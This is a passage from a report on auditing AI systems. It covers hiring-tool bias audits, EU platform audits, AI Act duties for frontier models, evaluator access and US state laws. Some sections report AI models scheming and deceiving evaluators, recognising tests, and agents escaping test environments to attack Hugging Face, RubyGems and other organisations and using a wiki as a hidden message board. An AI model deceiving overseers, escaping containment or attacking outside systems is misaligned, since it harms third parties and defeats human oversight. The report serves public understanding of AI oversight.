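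The ratio also does not account for who was qualified. The call-centre software in the earlier example would have a ratio of 0.69 (31 per cent of women shortlisted against 45 per cent of men), although its error rate was the same for qualified women and qualified men. A low ratio is a reason to investigate a tool, but a tool with a ratio near 1 may still treat people unfairly.

The ratio is unstable when groups are small. If a tool selects two of ten applicants from an ethnic group, and the highest selection rate for any group is 30 per cent, the ratio is 0.67. One more successful applicant would raise it to 1.00, and one fewer would cut it to 0.33. Even with the 350 people in the table, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the women's ratio is wide, running from about 0.45 to 0.98.

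A small group can also distort everyone else's result. If three of five applicants from another group succeed, their 60 per cent selection rate becomes the benchmark, and the ratio for a group with a 30 per cent rate falls from 1.00 to 0.50. DCWP therefore lets auditors exclude from the ratio calculations any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still report the group's numbers. Excluding small groups makes the other ratios more stable, but the excluded groups get no ratio.

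Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and DCWP does not allow auditors to infer it. Suppose another 100 people applied in the example, ten of them successfully, without stating their sex. The true ratio would be 0.53 if all of them were women and 0.86 if all were men. The published figure would be 0.67 either way, with a note that 100 people are missing from the calculation.

Employers can also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, if they have contributed their own data or have never used the tool before. Suppose the employer in the table shares an audit with a larger employer that selects 150 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. Together they select 30 per cent of the men and about 28 per cent of the women. Both can publish the pooled ratio of 0.92, which hides the first employer's ratio of 0.67. Pooling does help with small groups, so the sensible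 solution would be to publish the pooled ratio alongside each employer's own.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements, demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the difficulties of building software to automate these audits. Their firm sells auditing services, but the arithmetic above supports their account. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also leave open whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The scope matters because a recruiter can reject most of the women shortlisted by a tool with a good ratio.

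### Few published audits and weak enforcement

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how easily a job applicant could find the required audit reports and candidate notices. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports posted by 18 (under 5%) and notices posted by 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to publish one. They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most tools may have ratios that high, but an employer with a ratio of 0.67 has a good reason to give the interview a little more weight, so that it can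 treat the tool as outside the definition and not publish an audit.

The number of audits has since grown. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every public report they could find by early November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 bias audits. That is still few for a city with so many large employers, but the count does not show how many audits should exist.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the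 city's hotline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff also re-examined compliance at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where DCWP had found one. Outsiders still have trouble establishing whether the law covers a tool, so some of the 17 may not be violations. But the large gap between two reviews of the same companies under the same law suggests that DCWP's checks were superficial.

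Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. More inspections would help but would not close the gap in the definition. The AI Act deals with a similar problem by requiring providers who claim an exemption from the high-risk category to document their reasons and register the system. If New York required employers to file a short explanation of why a tool needs no audit, DCWP would at least know which tools to check.

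### The yearly audit of very large platforms

Article 37 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company has met all its duties under the DSA's chapter on online safety. These include handling reports of illegal content, explaining how recommendations work, protecting minors, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or public health.

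The auditor must have access to all relevant data and premises. It may not provide other services on the audited matters to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform chooses the auditor and checks that it meets these conditions.

Auditors can give different levels of assurance, meaning confidence in their conclusions. Limited assurance means they state only that they found nothing to suggest a problem, while reasonable assurance means they collected enough evidence to state that the company complies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires reasonable assurance for DSA audits and describes it as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence.

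For each duty, the auditor concludes that the platform complies ("positive"), complies but could improve something ("positive with comments"), or does not comply ("negative"). A single negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. It must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to EUR-Lex.

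Platforms have published two full rounds of reports. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares them:

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is of little use, because a platform that fails one duty gets the same label as one that fails twenty. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. In 2025, the hardest duty was to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how they could challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43 per cent of the reports.

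KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, describes the change between the rounds as a steady improvement, and some of it probably is. But the three percentages in each round add up to 100, so they appear to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If so, these statistics can improve when an auditor stops giving an opinion on a platform's weakest points.

### Missing conclusions and borrowed criteria

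In the first round of DSA audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the European Commission was investigating the companies. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found nothing in Article 37 that allows this. The auditors reasoned that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. They could have addressed this by stating what evidence they had examined, since reasonable assurance does not mean certainty.

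A platform can benefit when its auditor withholds conclusions, as the case of X (formerly Twitter) shows. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions on matters under investigation, and some were negative. For example, X said it had assessed the risks of its data practices but could not produce the assessment. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) recounts that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and replaced the firm with BDO. BDO withheld its conclusions on matters under investigation, as an industry group it belongs to advises members to do.

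In the second round, KPMG reached no negative conclusions on any individual duty for X, but its overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and the DSA does not forbid it. Of the 18 other platforms in both rounds, only AliExpress also changed auditors. Whatever X's reasons, the public now knows less about its management of systemic risks than it did after the first audit.

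AliExpress is a good test of whether it matters when auditors give no opinion. In the first round, its auditor gave none on how the marketplace managed systemic risks. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Among other failings, it found that sellers could easily avoid product checks by listing goods in the wrong category (datalawgy, *DSA tracker #10*). An auditor could have checked for this with a few trial listings.

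Where auditors did reach conclusions, they often measured the platform against its own definitions. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook interpreted this as a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY questioned such a definition. The Commission encourages this approach, because its rules direct auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. One advantage is that outsiders can now read the benchmarks and object to them.

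The auditors also did little testing of their own. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The audit firms used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works as described. These methods work much better for a fixed approval process than for a recommender system, whose output depends on what each user does. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or operated.

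Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users instead. To check the ban on profiling minors for advertising, for instance, an auditor could open accounts for fictional 15-year-olds, have half of them watch football videos, and see whether those accounts receive more football advertisements than the others. The length of a session or the design of an account can change the result, so auditors would need common rules for such tests.

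Platforms were still publishing the third round in early December 2026. Most now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, according to Scott and Jahangir. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a benchmark that the platforms did not write. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger their privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on this point for the second year running, but only a public authority can force it to comply.

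### Platform audits and the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus gives these audits a role under the AI Act. In recital 32, the European Union calls the DSA's duties on risk assessment, risk reduction and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI that is, or is built into, a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The recital does not exempt high-risk systems from conformity assessment, so a tool for ranking applicants offered to recruiters by a platform such as LinkedIn would still have to go through internal control.

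The DSA audit will matter most for AI that is not high-risk, such as an ordinary recommender system or a chatbot on a social network. The AI Act requires no conformity assessment of these systems, so the audit may be the only regular outside examination they get. X's chatbot Grok is an obvious candidate for such an audit. The Commission is investigating X over the risk that Grok generates sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce but, as Scott and Jahangir found, mostly discusses images made elsewhere. If an auditor withholds its conclusion because of the investigation, the audit report will contain little more than X's own account.

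Under the recital, officials also need the company's agreement before using information they obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. This protects companies that cooperate with an audit from having the material used against them in another case, but it also means that the AI Office may have to request the same documents again.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the audit duty will apply to it from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. It is not yet clear how much of the rest of ChatGPT the auditor must examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission disagrees, the audit could miss many conversations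 in which people ask for medical or personal advice and ChatGPT does not search the web.

### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, yet investors rely on the results every day. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes using financial auditing as a model for AI audits. The two AI regimes so far have only parts of it:

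| | Financial audit of a listed EU company | Local Law 144 | DSA audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | Shareholders, as a rule | Employer or vendor | Platform |
| Agreed criteria | Accounting standards | A formula, but no limit | Legal duties, often as the platform defines them |
| Materiality | A threshold for the accounts as a whole | None | The auditor's own threshold for each duty |
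| Liability of the auditor | Established rules, which differ by country | No special rules | No special rules in Article 37 |
| Public overseer of auditors | Yes | No | No |

Accounting standards determine, for example, when a company may count a sale as income. Two auditors can still disagree about a difficult contract, but the client cannot supply its own definition of income. Local Law 144 comes closest to this kind of fixed standard, because any competent auditor with the same data should calculate the same ratio. It achieves this precision by not specifying which ratio is acceptable, which is a harder question.

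Materiality is the size at which an error could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A common starting point is 5 per cent of profit before tax, so the auditor of a company with a pre-tax profit of €100 million may set the threshold at €5 million. The idea is harder to apply to a platform that sends users ten million notices and is late with 50,000, because that is only half a per cent but affects 50,000 people. DSA auditors have no established convention for setting a threshold in such cases, so two of them could judge the same record differently.

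A company can sue an auditor whose negligence causes it a loss, and in some countries investors can too. This gives auditors a reason to be careful, but they can defend themselves by showing that they followed accounting and auditing standards. DSA auditors have no settled standard for systemic risks. Albert thinks that fear of liability is an unspoken reason for their silence during investigations. Stricter liability alone might therefore lead auditors to reach even fewer conclusions.

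Shareholders normally appoint the financial auditor at their general meeting, under the EU rule in Better Regulation's *Article 37 Appointment of statutory auditors or audit firms*. They often just approve the board's proposal, but the auditor formally works for people who want to know whether management is telling the truth. Job applicants and platform users have no comparable say in choosing the auditor. Neither AI regime has adopted random assignment of auditors or payment from a central fund, the remedies that worked in the Gujarat trial.

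The most useful addition would probably be a public body that inspects auditors' work. DCWP supervises employers in New York, and the Commission supervises platforms under the DSA, but no authority regularly checks whether the evidence in auditors' files supports their conclusions. Financial regulators do this and can punish misconduct. According to Albert, the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence in work unrelated to X.

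Oversight does not prevent every failure. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. But there is evidence that inspections improve ordinary audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the American overseer could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because some governments blocked inspections. Auditors open to inspection more often reported weak internal controls and doubts about a client's survival, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. An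 overseer for AI audits could start work before anyone agrees on fairness thresholds for hiring tools, because it could still check whether auditors ran the tests they described.

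## Assessing general-purpose and frontier models

Someone who assesses hiring software knows whom it may harm and roughly how, because the software has one purpose. A general-purpose AI model can rank job applicants, explain a prescription and write computer code. Other companies also build many AI systems on it, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* points out, and its developer may never hear of most of these systems.

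Almost every step of product assessment relies on the product's intended purpose, which determines the risk class, the test conditions, the acceptable error rate and the warnings in the instructions. A boiler manufacturer can list the ways its boiler might leak gas, and a notified body can check the list, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use. When training ends, the developer does not yet know everything the model can do, and users find further abilities by phrasing requests differently or connecting the model to other software. Type examination also suits these models badly because developers may revise them several times a year.

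Legislators have mostly left ordinary uses to the rules for finished systems. If the call-centre company builds its hiring software on someone else's model, the software still has to go through internal control. Their rules for the models themselves focus on a few very serious risks and on frontier models, the most capable at any given time. Developers must assess those risks, explain how they manage them and report serious incidents, but they don't need anyone's approval to release a model.

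### The compute threshold

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and it gives that model's provider additional duties.

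A developer can estimate the figure before training begins:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens, and then by six, gives an estimate of the computation used to train it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations each parameter needs for each token during training. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

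The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It does so through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users.

The threshold's main advantage is that it is hard to dispute, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a matter of record, while a company can argue for months about whether the model is dangerous. However, the amount of computing is only loosely related to the harm a model could do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a model work longer on each problem after release. The Commission's power to designate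 models below the threshold is therefore important, but the Commission must first identify those models.

### The code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, the chairs who led the drafting wrote of difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but considered it the best framework of its kind in the world.

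Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Signatories have less legal certainty than manufacturers that follow a harmonised standard, because the code gives no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

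Signatories must give particular attention to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation (ALLAI, 2025). For cyberattacks, a developer might describe how someone could use the model to break into a hospital's network, test how far the model gets, and estimate how likely and how damaging such an attack would be. The developer then compares the result with the limits in its own safety framework and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

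The developer sends the AI Office a model report with its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It does not have to wait for a reply. If it acts in good faith and submits an interim report, it can send the full one up to 15 business days after release.

The developer sets its own limits, as providers of high-risk systems do under the draft standards. The code partly compensates for this by tying the quality of the work to current practice. Signatories accept that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk (European Commission, 2025). An evaluation that was adequate in 2025 may therefore be inadequate for a model released in 2027, even if the code does not change.

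### When outsiders must evaluate a model

Under the code, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of company practices, a company does not need an outside evaluator if its model is comparable in safety to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

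The exception for comparable models avoids needless testing, since a developer would learn little by repeating every test on a smaller, weaker version of an existing model. But the developer can rely on quick benchmarks to establish that the new model is no more dangerous, and these may miss a new ability that they were not designed to measure.

The exception for companies that find no evaluator could matter more. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the largest developers, reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that assessors designed their studies inconsistently because there were no technical standards for capability evaluations. Developers are partly responsible for the shortage, since evaluators need access to models and advance notice to gain experience. The code therefore requires companies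 to search early, for example through a public call, so a company that starts looking a week before release should not be able to use the exception.

Under the AI Act, a biometric provider without harmonised standards has to wait if no notified body has time to assess its system. Under the code, a company that finds no evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account, but it can still release the model.

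### What an evaluator needs

The code's phrase for the access that signatories owe outside evaluators is "adequate access", and its examples include the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and versions with the fewest safeguards. These and the other conditions of the work matter for different reasons:

| What the evaluator needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A version with few safeguards | If the public version refuses to answer, the evaluator learns about the refusal and not about the ability behind it |
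| The model's written reasoning | It may show that the model cheated or recognised the test |
| Time | Evaluators often need several attempts to find the best tools and instructions; the code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations |
| Internal documents | Training methods and the company's own test results show where to look |
| Freedom to publish | Otherwise the company can keep an unfavourable result to itself |

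When METR, an American non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had more information than evaluators usually got. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. Such a review can legitimately protect trade secrets, but readers cannot tell whether the company also used it to remove criticism.

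A company can also publish criticism of its own model. Apollo Research, a British evaluator that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too often. The public learned of this advice only because Anthropic chose to include it in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic said that it had since trained the model further.

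In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR saw a version without the public report's redactions, so it could judge whether the missing passages affected the conclusions. This arrangement protects secrets while giving outsiders some assurance about what they can't read, and would be a sensible minimum for other developers.

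Public authorities can now demand much more access than voluntary evaluators receive. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which has applied since August, the Commission can request a model's source code, its weights (the learned parameters), access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. To keep the company from seeing its test questions, the Commission can order the company to switch off the logs that record them.

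A notified body, by contrast, may examine a high-risk system's parameters only as a last resort. The implementing act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model for it. The Commission must consider whether an expert had a contract with the developer or a competitor during at least the previous 12 months. This rule makes experts more independent but may exclude some of the few people who have already tested such models.

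### The limits of capability tests

A capability test can show that a model can do something, but it seldom proves that the model cannot, because the evaluator may have used poor instructions or too few attempts. Researchers call this problem under-elicitation. The code requires methods that minimise it, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) explains in its comparison of dangerous-capability tests. For example, evaluators should give the model as much computing time and as many tools as a determined attacker would.

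The number of attempts alone can change a result. Some developers report a score called pass@5, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in five tries. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each independent try has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five. The higher figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, while the lower one better describes a user who asks once.

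Rare failures are hard to measure. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent test conversations. An evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations of that kind. For a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, this still allows for up to about 100,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but people who want to misuse a model will look for unusual cases.

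A model may recognise that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Apollo Research found that an early version often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's real intentions without substantial further experiments. Product assessors rarely have this problem. A boiler, for example, burns gas the same way whether or not an inspector is present. The closest parallel is a car that detects an emissions test and reduces its emissions until the test ends, but in that case engineers programmed the deception.

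Tests remain useful despite these limits. Finding a dangerous ability in a test is strong evidence of danger, and repeated tests show how quickly an ability is developing. It is much harder to justify releasing a model solely because a test didn't find a dangerous ability.

### How the EU has used its new powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

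The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a company also risks a fine if it gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

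The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a first request receives a second one before it can be fined.

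In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki as a message board without permission. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that thousands of agents were involved and that the incident took place in May.

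OpenAI submitted a report on the wiki incident, but the Commission would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI filed no formal report on its agents' attack in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out. Signatories of the code also have fixed deadlines, the shortest of which is two days, for incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But a deadline is of little use if a company can reasonably argue that the incident was not serious enough to require a report.

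Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the cases raise the open question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

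The companies have a good argument that the Act does not cover the incidents, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing for an intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to leave. However, a provider with models already on the market has a continuing duty to assess and reduce their risks. If a breach involved such a model, or revealed a weakness shared by models on sale, the Commission could argue that the provider had failed in this duty. People familiar with the cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

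Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it issues preliminary findings, a company will have at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases, the Commission can take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

Its ability to use these powers depends on a small staff. Shortly before enforcement began, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, which adds some expertise. So far, the EU's approach to these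 models resembles American car regulation, but it has no equivalent of a crash test that both the regulator and the manufacturer can repeat.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so Llama 3.1 on its own would not make Meta subject to the law. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

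A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models and uses outside assessors. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

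SB 53 does not require outside audits; legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have introduced annual audits from 2030. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer does not follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. The DSA similarly lets platforms define the terms on which auditors judge them. Publishing the frameworks offers some protection, because researchers and competitors can see which companies commit to very little.

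The list of reportable incidents is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, the agent's developer may have nothing to report unless the agent also deceived the developer in this way. The reporting duty might therefore not cover events like the Hugging Face breach, which regulators could learn from before anyone dies.

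New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a kind of pass mark, which the developer would have applied first. Legislators dropped the prohibition under an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul that brought the act close to SB 53. They kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53's and created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

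| | EU | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Required by the code, with two exceptions | Developer discloses its use | Developer discloses its use |
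| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU could fine a company with revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million. A penalty of $1 million would hardly affect that company's decisions, so the American laws depend much more on publicity and on the possibility that a false statement to a regulator can be useful evidence in other lawsuits.

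### Private verifiers and federal pre-emption

Some reformers want governments to license private organisations to set detailed safety rules and check whether developers follow them. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general license such organisations. A developer could have chosen to seek certification from one of them, which would have given it some legal protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that year.

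A private verifier could pay engineers more than a government office does and update its rules faster than a legislature. However, it would have more power than a notified body, because it would write many of the requirements and then sell assessments against them. Verifiers competing for a handful of large developers could also be rewarded for leniency. Letting a certificate weaken an injured person's claim in court would be risky without safeguards like those in the Gujarat trial.

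State laws may not last, because the federal government wants to limit them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with losing federal money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that regulate how companies develop AI models.

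An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 binds developers unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Supporters of pre-emption argue that models are available in every state and that fifty sets of rules would burden developers. This argument is weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act than for laws that conflict, because a company could publish almost the same framework to comply with both. If Congress overrode both laws without replacing them, the main US requirements to publish frontier safety frameworks would disappear.

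### Safety cases in nuclear power and aviation

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear regulation relies on safety cases. The operator must show the Office for Nuclear Regulation that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This means it must adopt a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator can stop the project at several points, such as before construction or before the operator first loads fuel.

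The British regulator also uses numerical targets. Its basic limit on the annual risk of death from accidents for a person living near a plant is one in 10,000, and the level it aims for is one in a million. Engineers estimate these risks by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and they know many of these rates from decades of operation. The estimates are uncertain, but the regulator can question each figure.

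Aviation agencies also use a numerical target when they decide whether to grant an airliner a type certificate. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as happening less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't demonstrate this through flight tests, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. They have to rely on the aircraft's design, including its backup systems, and on data about how often each part fails.

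| | Who must prove it? | What must they prove? | To whom? | Before which decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plant | Operator | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | Nuclear regulator | Permission for construction, first fuel and other major steps |
| Airliner | Manufacturer | The design meets every airworthiness rule | Aviation agency | Type certificate |
| Frontier model under the EU code | Developer | Risks are acceptable under its own criteria | AI Office, which receives a report | The developer's own decision to release |
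| Frontier model under SB 53 | Developer | It follows its published framework | The public, and the attorney general in a dispute | The developer's own decision to release |

The code's model report already contains much of a safety case, including the reasons for accepting the risks and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The main thing missing is an authority that the developer must convince before going ahead.

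In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that a safety case for advanced AI could use. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try, or that a trustworthy and more capable AI adviser considers it safe. As models improve, developers can rely less on inability and depend more on safeguards. After the escapes from test environments in 2026, a developer would therefore have to explain why its next test environment will hold when the previous one did not.

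### Should frontier models need a safety case?

The best argument for requiring a safety case is that the developer has the most information and would have to use it to justify its decision to release the model. At present, if a developer and the AI Office disagree about a model that is already on sale, the office has to build a case against it. If approval depended on a safety case, an unanswered question would delay the release. A safety case also works without detailed standards, because an assessor can challenge a specific claim, such as "no user could remove this safeguard", even if no standard defines how strong the safeguard must be.

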